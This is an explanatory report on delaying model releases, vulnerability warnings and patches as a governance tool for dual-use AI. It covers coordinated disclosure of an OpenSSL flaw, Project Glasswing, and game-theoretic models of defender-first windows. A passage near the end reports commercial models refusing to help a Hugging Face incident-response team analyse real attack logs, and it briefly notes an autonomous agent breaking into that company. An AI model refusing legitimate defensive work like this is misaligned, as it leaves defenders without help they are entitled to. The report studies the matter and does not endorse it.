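# Delaying releases, warnings and patches as a governance tool for dual-use AI

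## What a delay is, and who is kept waiting

A dual-use AI model is one that people can use for protection or other good ends, but also to cause harm. The clearest example is in software security, where a model that finds flaws in code helps maintainers fix them and also helps intruders break in. One common way for companies and governments to manage such models is to make people wait, either for the model or for something learned with its help.

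On 28 March 2026 Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a great many other programs use. An attacker could send a specially made signed email, and a program that checked the signature with OpenSSL might crash or, in some settings, run the attacker's code. Anthropic had to decide whom to tell, and when. An announcement to everyone would have given attackers the flaw before anybody had a fix, and silence would have left it for the next person to find. Calif, a security firm working with Anthropic, told OpenSSL's maintainers privately. OpenSSL (2026) dates that report to 27 April, and published a warning and a corrected version together on 9 June. The full technical explanation came out on 17 August, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2*, the company's own record of the flaw. (That record puts the report to OpenSSL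 on 28 May. But the Linux company Red Hat opened its entry on the same flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447 openssl* (2026), a day before that, so OpenSSL's date is the likelier one.)

### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or cryptography that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of one. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the machines it is installed on.

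Red Hat includes OpenSSL in its operating system. It released corrected packages for versions 9 and 10 of that system on 11 June, for version 8 on 16 June, and for some older editions under extended support only on 13 July. OpenSSL offered patches for its two oldest affected versions only to customers who pay for premium support. Anyone else running those versions had a public warning but no patch from OpenSSL.

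A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainer does not yet know of. An N-day is publicly known but not yet patched everywhere. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. The OpenSSL flaw was a zero-day until 27 April and an N-day from 9 June. In the six weeks between, it was neither, because OpenSSL knew of it and the public did not. Coordinated disclosure normally includes such a period, since the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes later, usually after a set deadline or a patch.

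Others may learn of the flaw during that stage under an embargo, an agreement among those told early to keep something secret until a set date or event. Red Hat's entry on the flaw is dated 27 May and gives a deadline of 9 June, the day OpenSSL disclosed the flaw, so Red Hat seems to have had about two weeks' notice. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, is critical of embargoes and by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

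All these arrangements aim to shorten the exposure window, the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability on systems that are not yet protected. The window opens as soon as one attacker knows of the flaw, which can be long before any public warning, and that attacker may have found it independently. Security researchers use the term rediscovery for cases where a second party finds a vulnerability that someone else is already holding back. The same OpenSSL advisory covers a different flaw, in the library's handling of encrypted messages, which four people reported separately between 12 March and 28 May, one of them at Anthropic. An unknown number of others may have found it without reporting it.

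### Five things to hold back

A holder can delay a release, a warning, a patch, an explanation or an evaluation result. People often treat these as the same, which causes most of the confusion in arguments about delay.

Releasing a model means making it available to users. A developer can do this all at once or through a staged release, adding people or functions at each step. A warning is notice that a flaw exists, and an explanation is a description of how the flaw works. The two can be published months apart. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It would withhold the technical description until 30 days after a fix, or until 90 days after the report if the vendor had not fixed the flaw by then. Anthropic withheld its explanation of the OpenSSL flaw for 69 days after the warning and patch were published.

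A maintainer may also hold back a finished patch so that several suppliers can publish on the same day, again because attackers read patches. Project Zero regards a public change to source code as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if the maintainer has not labelled it as a security fix.

Evaluation results, the findings of tests on what a model can do, can be hard to publish without revealing something else. When Anthropic described the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld most of its evidence because over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. The delay in patching forced a delay in publishing the evidence, so readers had to judge a very large claim on less than 1% of the vulnerabilities.

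### Five questions about any delay

Five questions are enough to describe nearly any delay: what someone holds back, who holds it, who gets it early, what ends the delay, and whether anyone can undo that ending.

Two cases from 2026 differ in whether the delay has a fixed end. Project Zero has long given software vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and since 13 November 2026 it has published flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor has fixed them (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and named no date for releasing it to anyone else.

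| Question | Project Zero's 90-day deadline | Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does someone hold back? | The details of one flaw | A whole model |
| Who holds it? | The researchers who found the flaw | The company that built the model |
| Who gets it early? | The vendor who must write the patch | Roughly 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June |
| What ends the delay? | The calendar | The company's judgement that its safeguards are strong enough |
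| Can anyone undo the ending? | No | Yes, while the model runs only on servers the company controls |

They differ most in the fourth row. A vendor who gets a report from Project Zero knows that day when the details will appear, with a few exceptions, such as flaws that attackers are already using. The team chose a fixed date because its researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade before Project Zero existed. Many fixes took more than six months in that time, and some never came. The team is now shortening the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

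People waiting for a model like Mythos Preview had a condition to go by, which was much less useful to them than a date. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that general release would need. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards it judged robust enough. Perhaps the safeguards were finished that week, or perhaps the earlier statement was cautious. An outsider could not have guessed the release date from the earlier statement.

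The last row depends on how a developer releases a model. If customers reach it over the internet, the developer can switch it off. Anthropic did so three days after launching Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and the company disabled it for every customer to comply. Anthropic later restored access. Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download. A developer who has published them cannot switch the model off, because copies are on other people's machines. Published details of a flaw cannot be recalled either. A holder who is unsure can therefore wait another week and still publish, but cannot undo publication.

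### Bans, secrets and gates

Other restrictions, such as bans and permanent secrecy, can look like delays from the outside, but in a delay the holder expects to hand the thing over. Under a ban, an authority forbids something for as long as the ban stands, and nobody it covers is waiting for a release. Under permanent secrecy, the holder never intends to disclose. The boundary is not always sharp. Before Project Zero existed, the researchers who later joined it left the timing of disclosure to vendors, and the reports that vendors never acted on in effect became secrets, although nobody had decided that they should.

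Mythos Preview is also a borderline case between delay and permanent withholding. In a passage of the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic gave no plan to make the model generally available but mentioned eventually offering models of its class at scale. On a strict reading, Anthropic withheld this model for good but only delayed general access to its level of capability.

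Lasting access control decides what people can use by who they are or what they ask for, and its restrictions don't expire with time. Anthropic took this approach in its June launch, offering one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is for vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and has some of those safeguards lifted. An ordinary customer who wants the hacking functions is not waiting for anything, while a security firm that hopes to join the wider access programme, which Anthropic promised without giving a date, is still waiting.

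*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also formalizes this distinction, comparing four release policies for a dual-use model. Under controlled access, the provider decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders have the model before its public release at a time *τ*. This policy is a delay because it sets *τ*, which controlled access does not. The other two policies release open weights at once, one with default safeguards and one without.

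### Delay by choice and delay by backlog

In the cases so far, somebody decided to wait. Much of the waiting in software security happens instead because there are too few people to do the work. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, of which 1,862 had been reported to maintainers. Another 3,225 findings had gone directly to maintainers without outside review, for a total of 5,087 reports. Maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight.

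Maintainers had already heard about some of the confirmed but unreported flaws from someone else. The company says it did not report the many others because of "capacity limitations", with human review as the slowest step. A maintainer who does not hear about a flaw for that reason is as exposed as one from whom a researcher deliberately withholds it.

A company can end a chosen delay by changing its mind, but clearing a backlog takes more reviewers, better tools or fewer reports. A strict deadline speeds up a vendor who is dawdling but may do little for one who has too many reports to handle. Silvanovich reports that when Project Zero consulted vendors on its new policy, they said some might accept missing a deadline they could not meet and stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn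 out and give up".

A delay can be both chosen and caused by a backlog. In its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it findings in large numbers. Anthropic chooses this delay, but only because of the project's backlog. The month between Claude's discovery of the OpenSSL flaw and the report to OpenSSL may also have been mostly backlog, since people had to reproduce and check the flaw, though Anthropic's record does not give the reason.

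### Two opposed claims

Supporters of delay claim that it provides protection. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, gives the main reason. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker needs only a working exploit, so if both get the same model on the same day, the attacker speeds up more than the defender. Early access for defenders offsets this advantage, and the study favours it over withholding a model entirely. Willison, who was denied access to Mythos Preview, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

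The opposing claim is that delay entrenches those already ahead. Commey observes that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute, such as a rival model, a stolen copy or independent discovery. A state agency or a rich criminal group may have several substitutes, while a volunteer who maintains a small software library probably has none, so the restriction can delay the volunteer for longer than either of them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* adds that schools, hospitals and utilities outside the early-access programmes may move to the services of the few large companies that have early access. These incumbents gain while others wait, whether or not they wanted the delay.

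Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Casual attackers have even fewer substitutes for the model than the volunteer does, so an open release would give them nearly its full benefit.

Both claims can be true of a single delay. In the OpenSSL case, Red Hat apparently had two weeks' notice, and its customers on current versions had a patch two days after the public warning. Users of the oldest OpenSSL versions who had no support contract got the warning at the same time as attackers, and OpenSSL gave them nothing to install. According to Commey, a defender-first window gives a real head start only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. That depends on how fast the defenders work, and the head start's value to everyone else depends on how many of the exposed systems those defenders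 look after.

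## When a head start protects defenders

The case for letting defenders go first rests on five premises:

1. Defenders get the model or the finding before attackers do.
2. They turn it into working protection before the delay ends.
3. Attackers have no substitute in the meantime.
4. The defenders who go first look after most of the systems at risk.
5. Waiting costs less than the protection is worth.

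All five premises can hold to different degrees, and the case for a head start fails if any one falls far enough short. Early access does nothing for a hospital whose security team has no time to use it, and little for anyone if attackers steal a copy in the first week. Economists were studying most of these premises well before AI could find software flaws, in work on how long to keep a flaw secret.

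### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor forever

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long a body such as CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, should keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on a patch. In their model, a planner who cares about harm to society as a whole sets a protected period of secrecy, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch.

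Without outside pressure, the vendor typically patches later than society would want, presumably because it pays for the patch while its customers bear most of the damage from an attack. The planner can influence this timing by deciding when to publish the flaw. Once the flaw is public, attacks rise and customers complain, so a vendor that knows the publication date in advance has a reason to finish the patch earlier.

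Publishing a flaw on the first day helps attackers no matter how fast the vendor then works, but if it is never published, the vendor can put off fixing it while anyone who finds it independently keeps using it. The first few days of secrecy help a great deal because the vendor spends them on the patch. Each later day helps less, while the chance that an attacker has found the flaw keeps growing. The best deadline is the point at which one more day of secrecy would do as much harm as good.

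That point comes sooner than vendors would like. The planner shortens the period to put pressure on the vendor, sometimes until the patch and the publication fall on the same day. A longer period does not always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, the planner gains leverage and shortens the period further. Workarounds can also raise the total harm, because users who have one may leave the others worse off.

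How long a flaw can safely stay secret depends on how soon somebody else finds it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, cites an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate a 90-day deadline is fairly safe. If AI makes rediscovery common, waiting becomes riskier and the best deadline moves earlier. Similarly, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) finds that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when zero-days are easy for the hacker to find. If they are hard to find, the update reveals a flaw that would otherwise have been out of the hacker's reach, which exposes users who don't install it. A hacker who can find zero-days easily will attack anyway, so the update at least protects the people who install it.

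Newer work on AI models adopts this structure. Commey replaces rediscovery with an attacker's acquisition of a substitute model, and the vendor's patch with deployment by the selected defenders. In the 2008 model a deadline makes the vendor work faster, but the defenders in Commey's model and in *The Oracle's Gambit* work at the same underlying speed whether they have a month or two years. Both newer models therefore probably overstate the benefits of long windows slightly, since real security teams tend to delay work when no deadline is near.

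### The chance that a window works

Commey turns the condition for a real head start, protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release, into a single probability. Defenders finish, and attackers find their substitute, at random moments, each at a constant rate. Call the defenders' deployment rate *m* and the attackers' substitution rate *s*, both per year, so that a rate of 4 means an average wait of three months. If the window lasts *T* years, the chance of success is

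P = [m / (m + s)] × [1 − exp(−(m + s)T)]

The formula can be read as describing two alarm clocks that ring at random times, one for defenders and one for attackers. The first bracket is the chance that the defenders' clock rings first. The second is the chance that at least one clock rings before the window closes. The two chances are independent for clocks of this kind, so they multiply.

| Defenders' average wait | Attackers' average wait | Window | Chance of success |
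|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |
| About 5 months (m = 2.5) | About 13 months (s = 0.95) | 1 year | 0.70 |
| About 5 months (m = 2.5) | About 13 months (s = 0.95) | 63 days | 0.33 |

Commey uses the top row to warn against judging a window by its length. In a one-year window, attackers who need three months will usually beat defenders who need two years, and even a window with no end would succeed only one time in nine. The rates in the other rows are the baseline of Commey's computer model, and they are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured. The 63 days are the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its launch of Fable 5.

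At baseline rates, the year-long window fails mostly because attackers acquire a substitute before defenders finish patching, while the 63-day window fails mostly because defenders run out of time. Attackers have only about a 15% chance of acquiring a substitute in 63 days, and even with no attackers, defenders would finish only 35% of the time. Doubling the defenders' speed raises their chance of finishing first within the 63 days from 0.33 to 0.54, while halving the attackers' speed raises it only to 0.34. If the real rates are near these, a developer planning a short window would do better to spend money on helping its partners patch than on making substitutes harder to get.

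The simplification of constant rates matters more for short windows than for long ones. It gives attackers some chance of getting a substitute on the first day, which is reasonable if they steal it but not if they must wait months for a rival developer to catch up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. If four months were a hard minimum, nobody would get a substitute from a rival developer within 63 days. Commey, who reports the figure, warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs. The formula also leaves out mitigations that don't work, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders.

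### When restriction delays the wrong people

Commey's model also quantifies the concern that restriction delays a volunteer maintainer for longer than a state agency. The agency might build its own model, steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign release, and the rates at which such routes provide access add together. If three routes would each take three years on average, the combined wait averages one year, and closing one route lengthens it only to eighteen months.

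At baseline, a policy that targets sophisticated attackers (Commey's term for those with the means to seek substitutes) makes them wait about 13 months on average, while defenders in general wait about 17. Commey proves that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders, counting nearer years more heavily, if and only if the attackers have the higher substitution rate.

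At the same rates, after a year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. A release raises both to 100%, so it adds 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If attackers instead found substitutes slowly (a rate of 0.2) and defenders found them quickly (1.5), release would add about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. Release can also favour attackers when a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

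In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the threshold that attackers' substitution rate must pass for release to beat controlled access. If attackers could never get a substitute, release would usually do net harm, because it would arm them and its benefits to everyone else would offset only part of the damage. The fraction θ is that net harm divided by the damage that sophisticated attackers would do with the released AI. If the benefits offset a fifth of the damage, θ is 0.8.

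Now let attackers acquire substitutes at rate *s*. Some of the damage happens under control anyway, and its discounted share is s / (s + ρ), where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Release wins when this share is larger than θ, that is, when

s > ρθ / (1 − θ)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a θ of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.35, so release is the better choice if attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average. A θ of 0.8 raises the threshold to 1.4, which shortens that time to under nine months, and a θ of 0.9 raises it to 3.15, which shortens the time to under four months. The argument that "they'll get it anyway" therefore depends heavily on how much release benefits everyone else.

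Some models have no threshold. If casual attackers would do enough damage, or if the harm from weights that can't be recalled is large enough, restricting access is better however fast sophisticated attackers move. Release is better when the benefits of access are large enough, even if sophisticated attackers have no substitute for the model. The threshold is lower when many independent maintainers would use the model for useful security work. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restriction doesn't change that state's capability, so the decision depends only on what other people would do with a release and what defenders would lose without one.

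### The 2,048-point comparison

In Commey's fuller model, which compares all four release policies, a large capability gap between attackers and defenders is disproportionately worse than a small one. Thirteen of the model's inputs vary, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse, and how well default safeguards deter it. Commey chose a range for each input, spread 2,048 combinations evenly across the ranges, and found the best policy for each combination. A second set of combinations covers wider ranges.

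| Policy | Best at this share of points | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares are not odds, so the 43.6% does not mean that safeguarded open weights have a 44% chance of being the right choice for the next model. Commey chose the ranges and spaced the points evenly within them, and nobody has evidence that the true values are equally likely to lie anywhere in those ranges, or that they lie inside them. Widening the ranges nearly doubles the share for controlled access, and narrowing them cuts it to 7.7%.

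The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs change the winner. Controlled access wins at 2.5% of points where casual misuse is lowest and at 38.2% where it is highest. Its share of wins falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grow. Changing attackers' substitution speed, which is central to Commey's argument, moves that share only from 25.3% to 12.9%. Someone making a real release decision might do better to start with casual attackers than with states.

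At the baseline, the best option is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. This result does not support a very long head start, because by Commey's formula a one-year window already succeeds 70% of the time, and extending it to 1.72 years adds only two percentage points. Most of the benefit of the extra months must come from delaying casual misuse and the irreversible harms of open weights. Commey also cautions that the optimum is close to the model's two-year maximum. Many of the window's other wins are narrow, and 118 out of 642 are near ties.

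### The race between the patch and the exploit

In Commey's model, defenders deploy their protection in a single step. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, splits that step into several. A laboratory first chooses how long to keep a new AI model from the attacker. Then a defender and an attacker play 48 weekly rounds over one, two or three flaws. In each round, both sides try one action on one flaw, each with a chance of success that depends on the AI model that side is using.

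In the game, the defender takes four steps (find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it), and the patch then spreads to users over nine weeks. The attacker takes two steps (find the flaw, write an exploit) and can then attack every week until the patch has reached everyone. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from it to the flaw instead of searching.

The success rates give a feel for the race. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance per week of finding the flaw. The attacker then has a 26% chance per week of writing an exploit, while the defender has a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of finishing the tests. An action with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average, so the average times for a single flaw follow from simple addition:

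| Model both sides use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

On Landolt and colleagues' rates, the defender ships first on average with the two older models and falls behind only from Opus 4.5 onwards. They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but the defender had more steps with the older models too. The attacker took the lead because newer models improved at writing exploits faster than they improved at writing and testing patches.

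When the attacker and defender always get the newest model at the same time, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Defender welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is a week of damage from an exploit that nobody has patched against. Better models help the defender patch sooner, but the attacker's first strike also comes sooner and users install patches no faster than before, which nearly cancels the benefit.

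A head start lets the defender finish first, in about 10 weeks with Mythos Preview, while an attacker still using Opus 4.6 needs about 12. In the game with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to withhold the model from the attacker for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This improves defender welfare by 3.48 over immediate public release and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 back to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides leaves the attacker slightly ahead, as before.

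The 24-week figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Five AI personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, estimated the success rates from benchmark results, and all five ran on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues tested their result by drawing rates at random from the spread of the personas' estimates, and a window was best in 80% to 95% of draws. But personas running on one model probably share most of their errors, so the spread is likely too narrow and the test too easy to pass.

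The window also halves, to 12 weeks, when the game has one flaw instead of two. Some of that is likely to be an artefact of the game, because the defender can take only one action a week, on one flaw, whereas a large vendor has many teams working at once. Nobody knows how long the window would be for the thousands of flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds.

Two further inputs strongly affect the result. The first is the 0.05 units that the laboratory loses for each week of delay, which can't be determined from public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and then picked one for which a medium-length window does best, so that result is partly due to their choice. The second is the nine-week spread of patches, which they took from an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw (the match with the 63 days of the 2026 window is a coincidence). Full coverage after nine weeks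 is optimistic for some software, since a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large companies.

Some of the simplifications work against the window, or at least don't favour it. The attacker in the game cares only about damage and uses up no resources by attacking, so the total harm is an upper bound. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. No real defender can do this, and it makes defenders look stronger than they are, with or without a window.

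The most serious omission is leakage. The attacker is assumed to stay exactly one generation behind throughout the window, with no stolen copy or rival model to use. A 24-week window is about five and a half months, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight systems, so the assumption might just about hold for those systems, but the lag doesn't protect against theft.

### Where the two models agree and differ

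At the central settings of both models, a defender-first window does better than immediate release or withholding the AI model indefinitely. Both results depend heavily on how fast defenders turn access into a patch. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates one by one, those for patch testing and patch writing had the most influence on both attacks and defender welfare, which is consistent with Commey's calculation for a short window. In both models, giving attackers and defenders the same thing on the same day does not by itself put defenders ahead.

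They differ by a factor of almost four on how long to wait, 1.72 years against 24 weeks. Commey's window also postpones misuse by casual attackers and the irreversible step of publishing weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* has no casual attackers, and every week of delay is a loss to its laboratory. At Commey's baseline rates, a 24-week window has a 58% chance of giving a real head start. At the pessimistic rates in the top row of the first table, the chance is about 10%.

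They also rest on different assumptions. *The Oracle's Gambit* represents everyone at risk as a single defender, so the chosen defenders protect the whole world by construction. It also assumes that attackers have no substitutes. Commey's model lets attackers find substitutes and gives the chosen defenders less than half the reach of an open release (0.48 against 1.00), though both figures are assumed. Neither model includes an observed figure for the harm that waiting does to people without early access. Evidence on these assumptions has to come from what has happened in practice.

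### The premises against the 2026 evidence

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. It follows 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The study period runs from six months before the April launch to six months after. The data come from the public record of software flaws, which gives each flaw's publication date and often names its finder.

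The 13 firms clearly got the model first and used it. Their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The number of flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. The comparison with Chinese firms somewhat inflates the estimated rise, because those firms are smaller and report flaws under different rules. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the rise was about 40%, although Mosk could follow those firms only until May, before the biggest increases.

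Other defenders can lose access when they need it. Commey reports that an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the commercial models refused, apparently because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards classified them as an attack. The team finished the job on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is one incident, and nobody has counted how often such refusals happen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, adds that price, infrastructure or another state's export decision can leave a country's defenders without AI tools while its adversaries keep theirs.

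Under the extra load, vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on researchers' findings, about as fast as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. That covers only flaws that vendors fixed and published. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. Most of the flaws found had not yet been patched.

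*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this kind of pile-up as a queue. If 50 confirmed flaws arrive each week and a team can fix 40, the backlog grows by 10 a week, and it gets worse if the team sorts reports badly under pressure. Commey's *m* is a fixed number, but in a queue a better AI model can lower it by adding to the team's workload. Defenders also have to prove that their tools are reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, a constraint that attackers don't have.

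**Attackers without substitutes.** A model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for exploiting them. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up within months at finding flaws and proving them real, but lagged further behind at writing exploits. On a test of exploit writing that Mosk cites, GLM 5.2 scored 21.4 against 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

Attacks did not surge. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the 13 firms published each month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share of published flaws that they exploited fell, but mainly because the firms published more flaws. With counts this small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a much smaller increase. It is also too early to tell whether the head start worked. Attackers weren't using the extra flaws, so fixing them helps only if attackers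 would have found them later with a comparable model. Mosk thinks that most of the zero-days used in those six months predate the launch.

**A head start protects defenders better when it covers most of those at risk.** By a crude measure, Glasswing's first group did not. Of the 1,624 flaws in Mosk's figures that were published between January 2024 and March 2026 and that attackers had exploited by late October, only 221, about 14%, were in the 13 firms' products. This measure understates Glasswing's coverage, because a flaw in Windows exposes far more machines than one in an obscure website plugin, and because partners also worked on open-source code that others use. Some protection also spread to other vendors by accident. Outside researchers who had specialised in the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than before and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code,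 though part of the fall may continue an older trend.

The premise that a head start's benefits outweigh its harms has the least evidence. A developer can estimate the revenue it loses each week, but nobody records the harm to excluded defenders and their customers. A developer that profits from keeping a model scarce may also wait longer than society would want, which is a reason not to leave the estimate to the developer alone.

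Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a decision would need. Two are how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders would each take to get an adequate substitute. The others are the time from access to deployed protection, the harm from attackers whom only a public release would enable, the extra security work that wider access would produce, and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. Landolt and colleagues' game would also need success rates observed in real patching teams and a curve of how patches spread for each kind of software.

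The time from access to deployed protection is probably the most valuable of these for short windows, and it is also one of the easiest to collect. Each Glasswing partner could record the day it received the model, the day it shipped each resulting patch, and the share of its customers' machines that had installed the patch a month later. Mosk could not see the undisclosed flaws or the installations, so nobody outside the programme can currently work out *m*.

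## Delaying the release of a model

Two release decisions give some idea of what a delay can achieve. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text generator that others soon copied. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, a model that was harder to copy and much more dangerous.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. In May it moved to a staged release and published a version with 355 million parameters, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

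In August, two recent Brown University graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, so anyone could download a comparable model during the last ten weeks of OpenAI's delay. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the harms that OpenAI feared had not appeared by November, and the existence of alternatives probably also influenced its decision to publish the full model. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this is only a weak sign that the delay worked, since GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth misusing.

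Some researchers at the time thought the delay was a wise precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. Outsiders could not settle the argument because they could not test the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress that the staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. It did not become the norm, and over the next seven years most developers tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

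### The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic published far more evidence on 7 April 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

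In a second test, they ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means taking complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never got further. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one by morning. This matters more for the release decision than the benchmark scores do, because a model that beginners can use for hacking creates new attackers as well as speeding up existing ones. In Commey's comparison of release policies, whether controlled access came out best depended heavily on the amount of casual misuse.

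The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-run security team.

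Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security researchers had feared, but fuzzing is now a standard tool of defence. They expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, although attackers could gain in the short term if laboratories are careless about releases. They did not argue for withholding such models indefinitely. Project Glasswing was meant to cover the transition by letting defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

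Even so, the suspicion of publicity-seeking returned. The Decoder quotes Willison as saying that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

### The condition for release

In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, refine them there, and only then make Mythos-class models broadly available. On 22 May, the company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was waiting because safeguards were not yet strong enough. It also expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon, which is a reason not to wait long.

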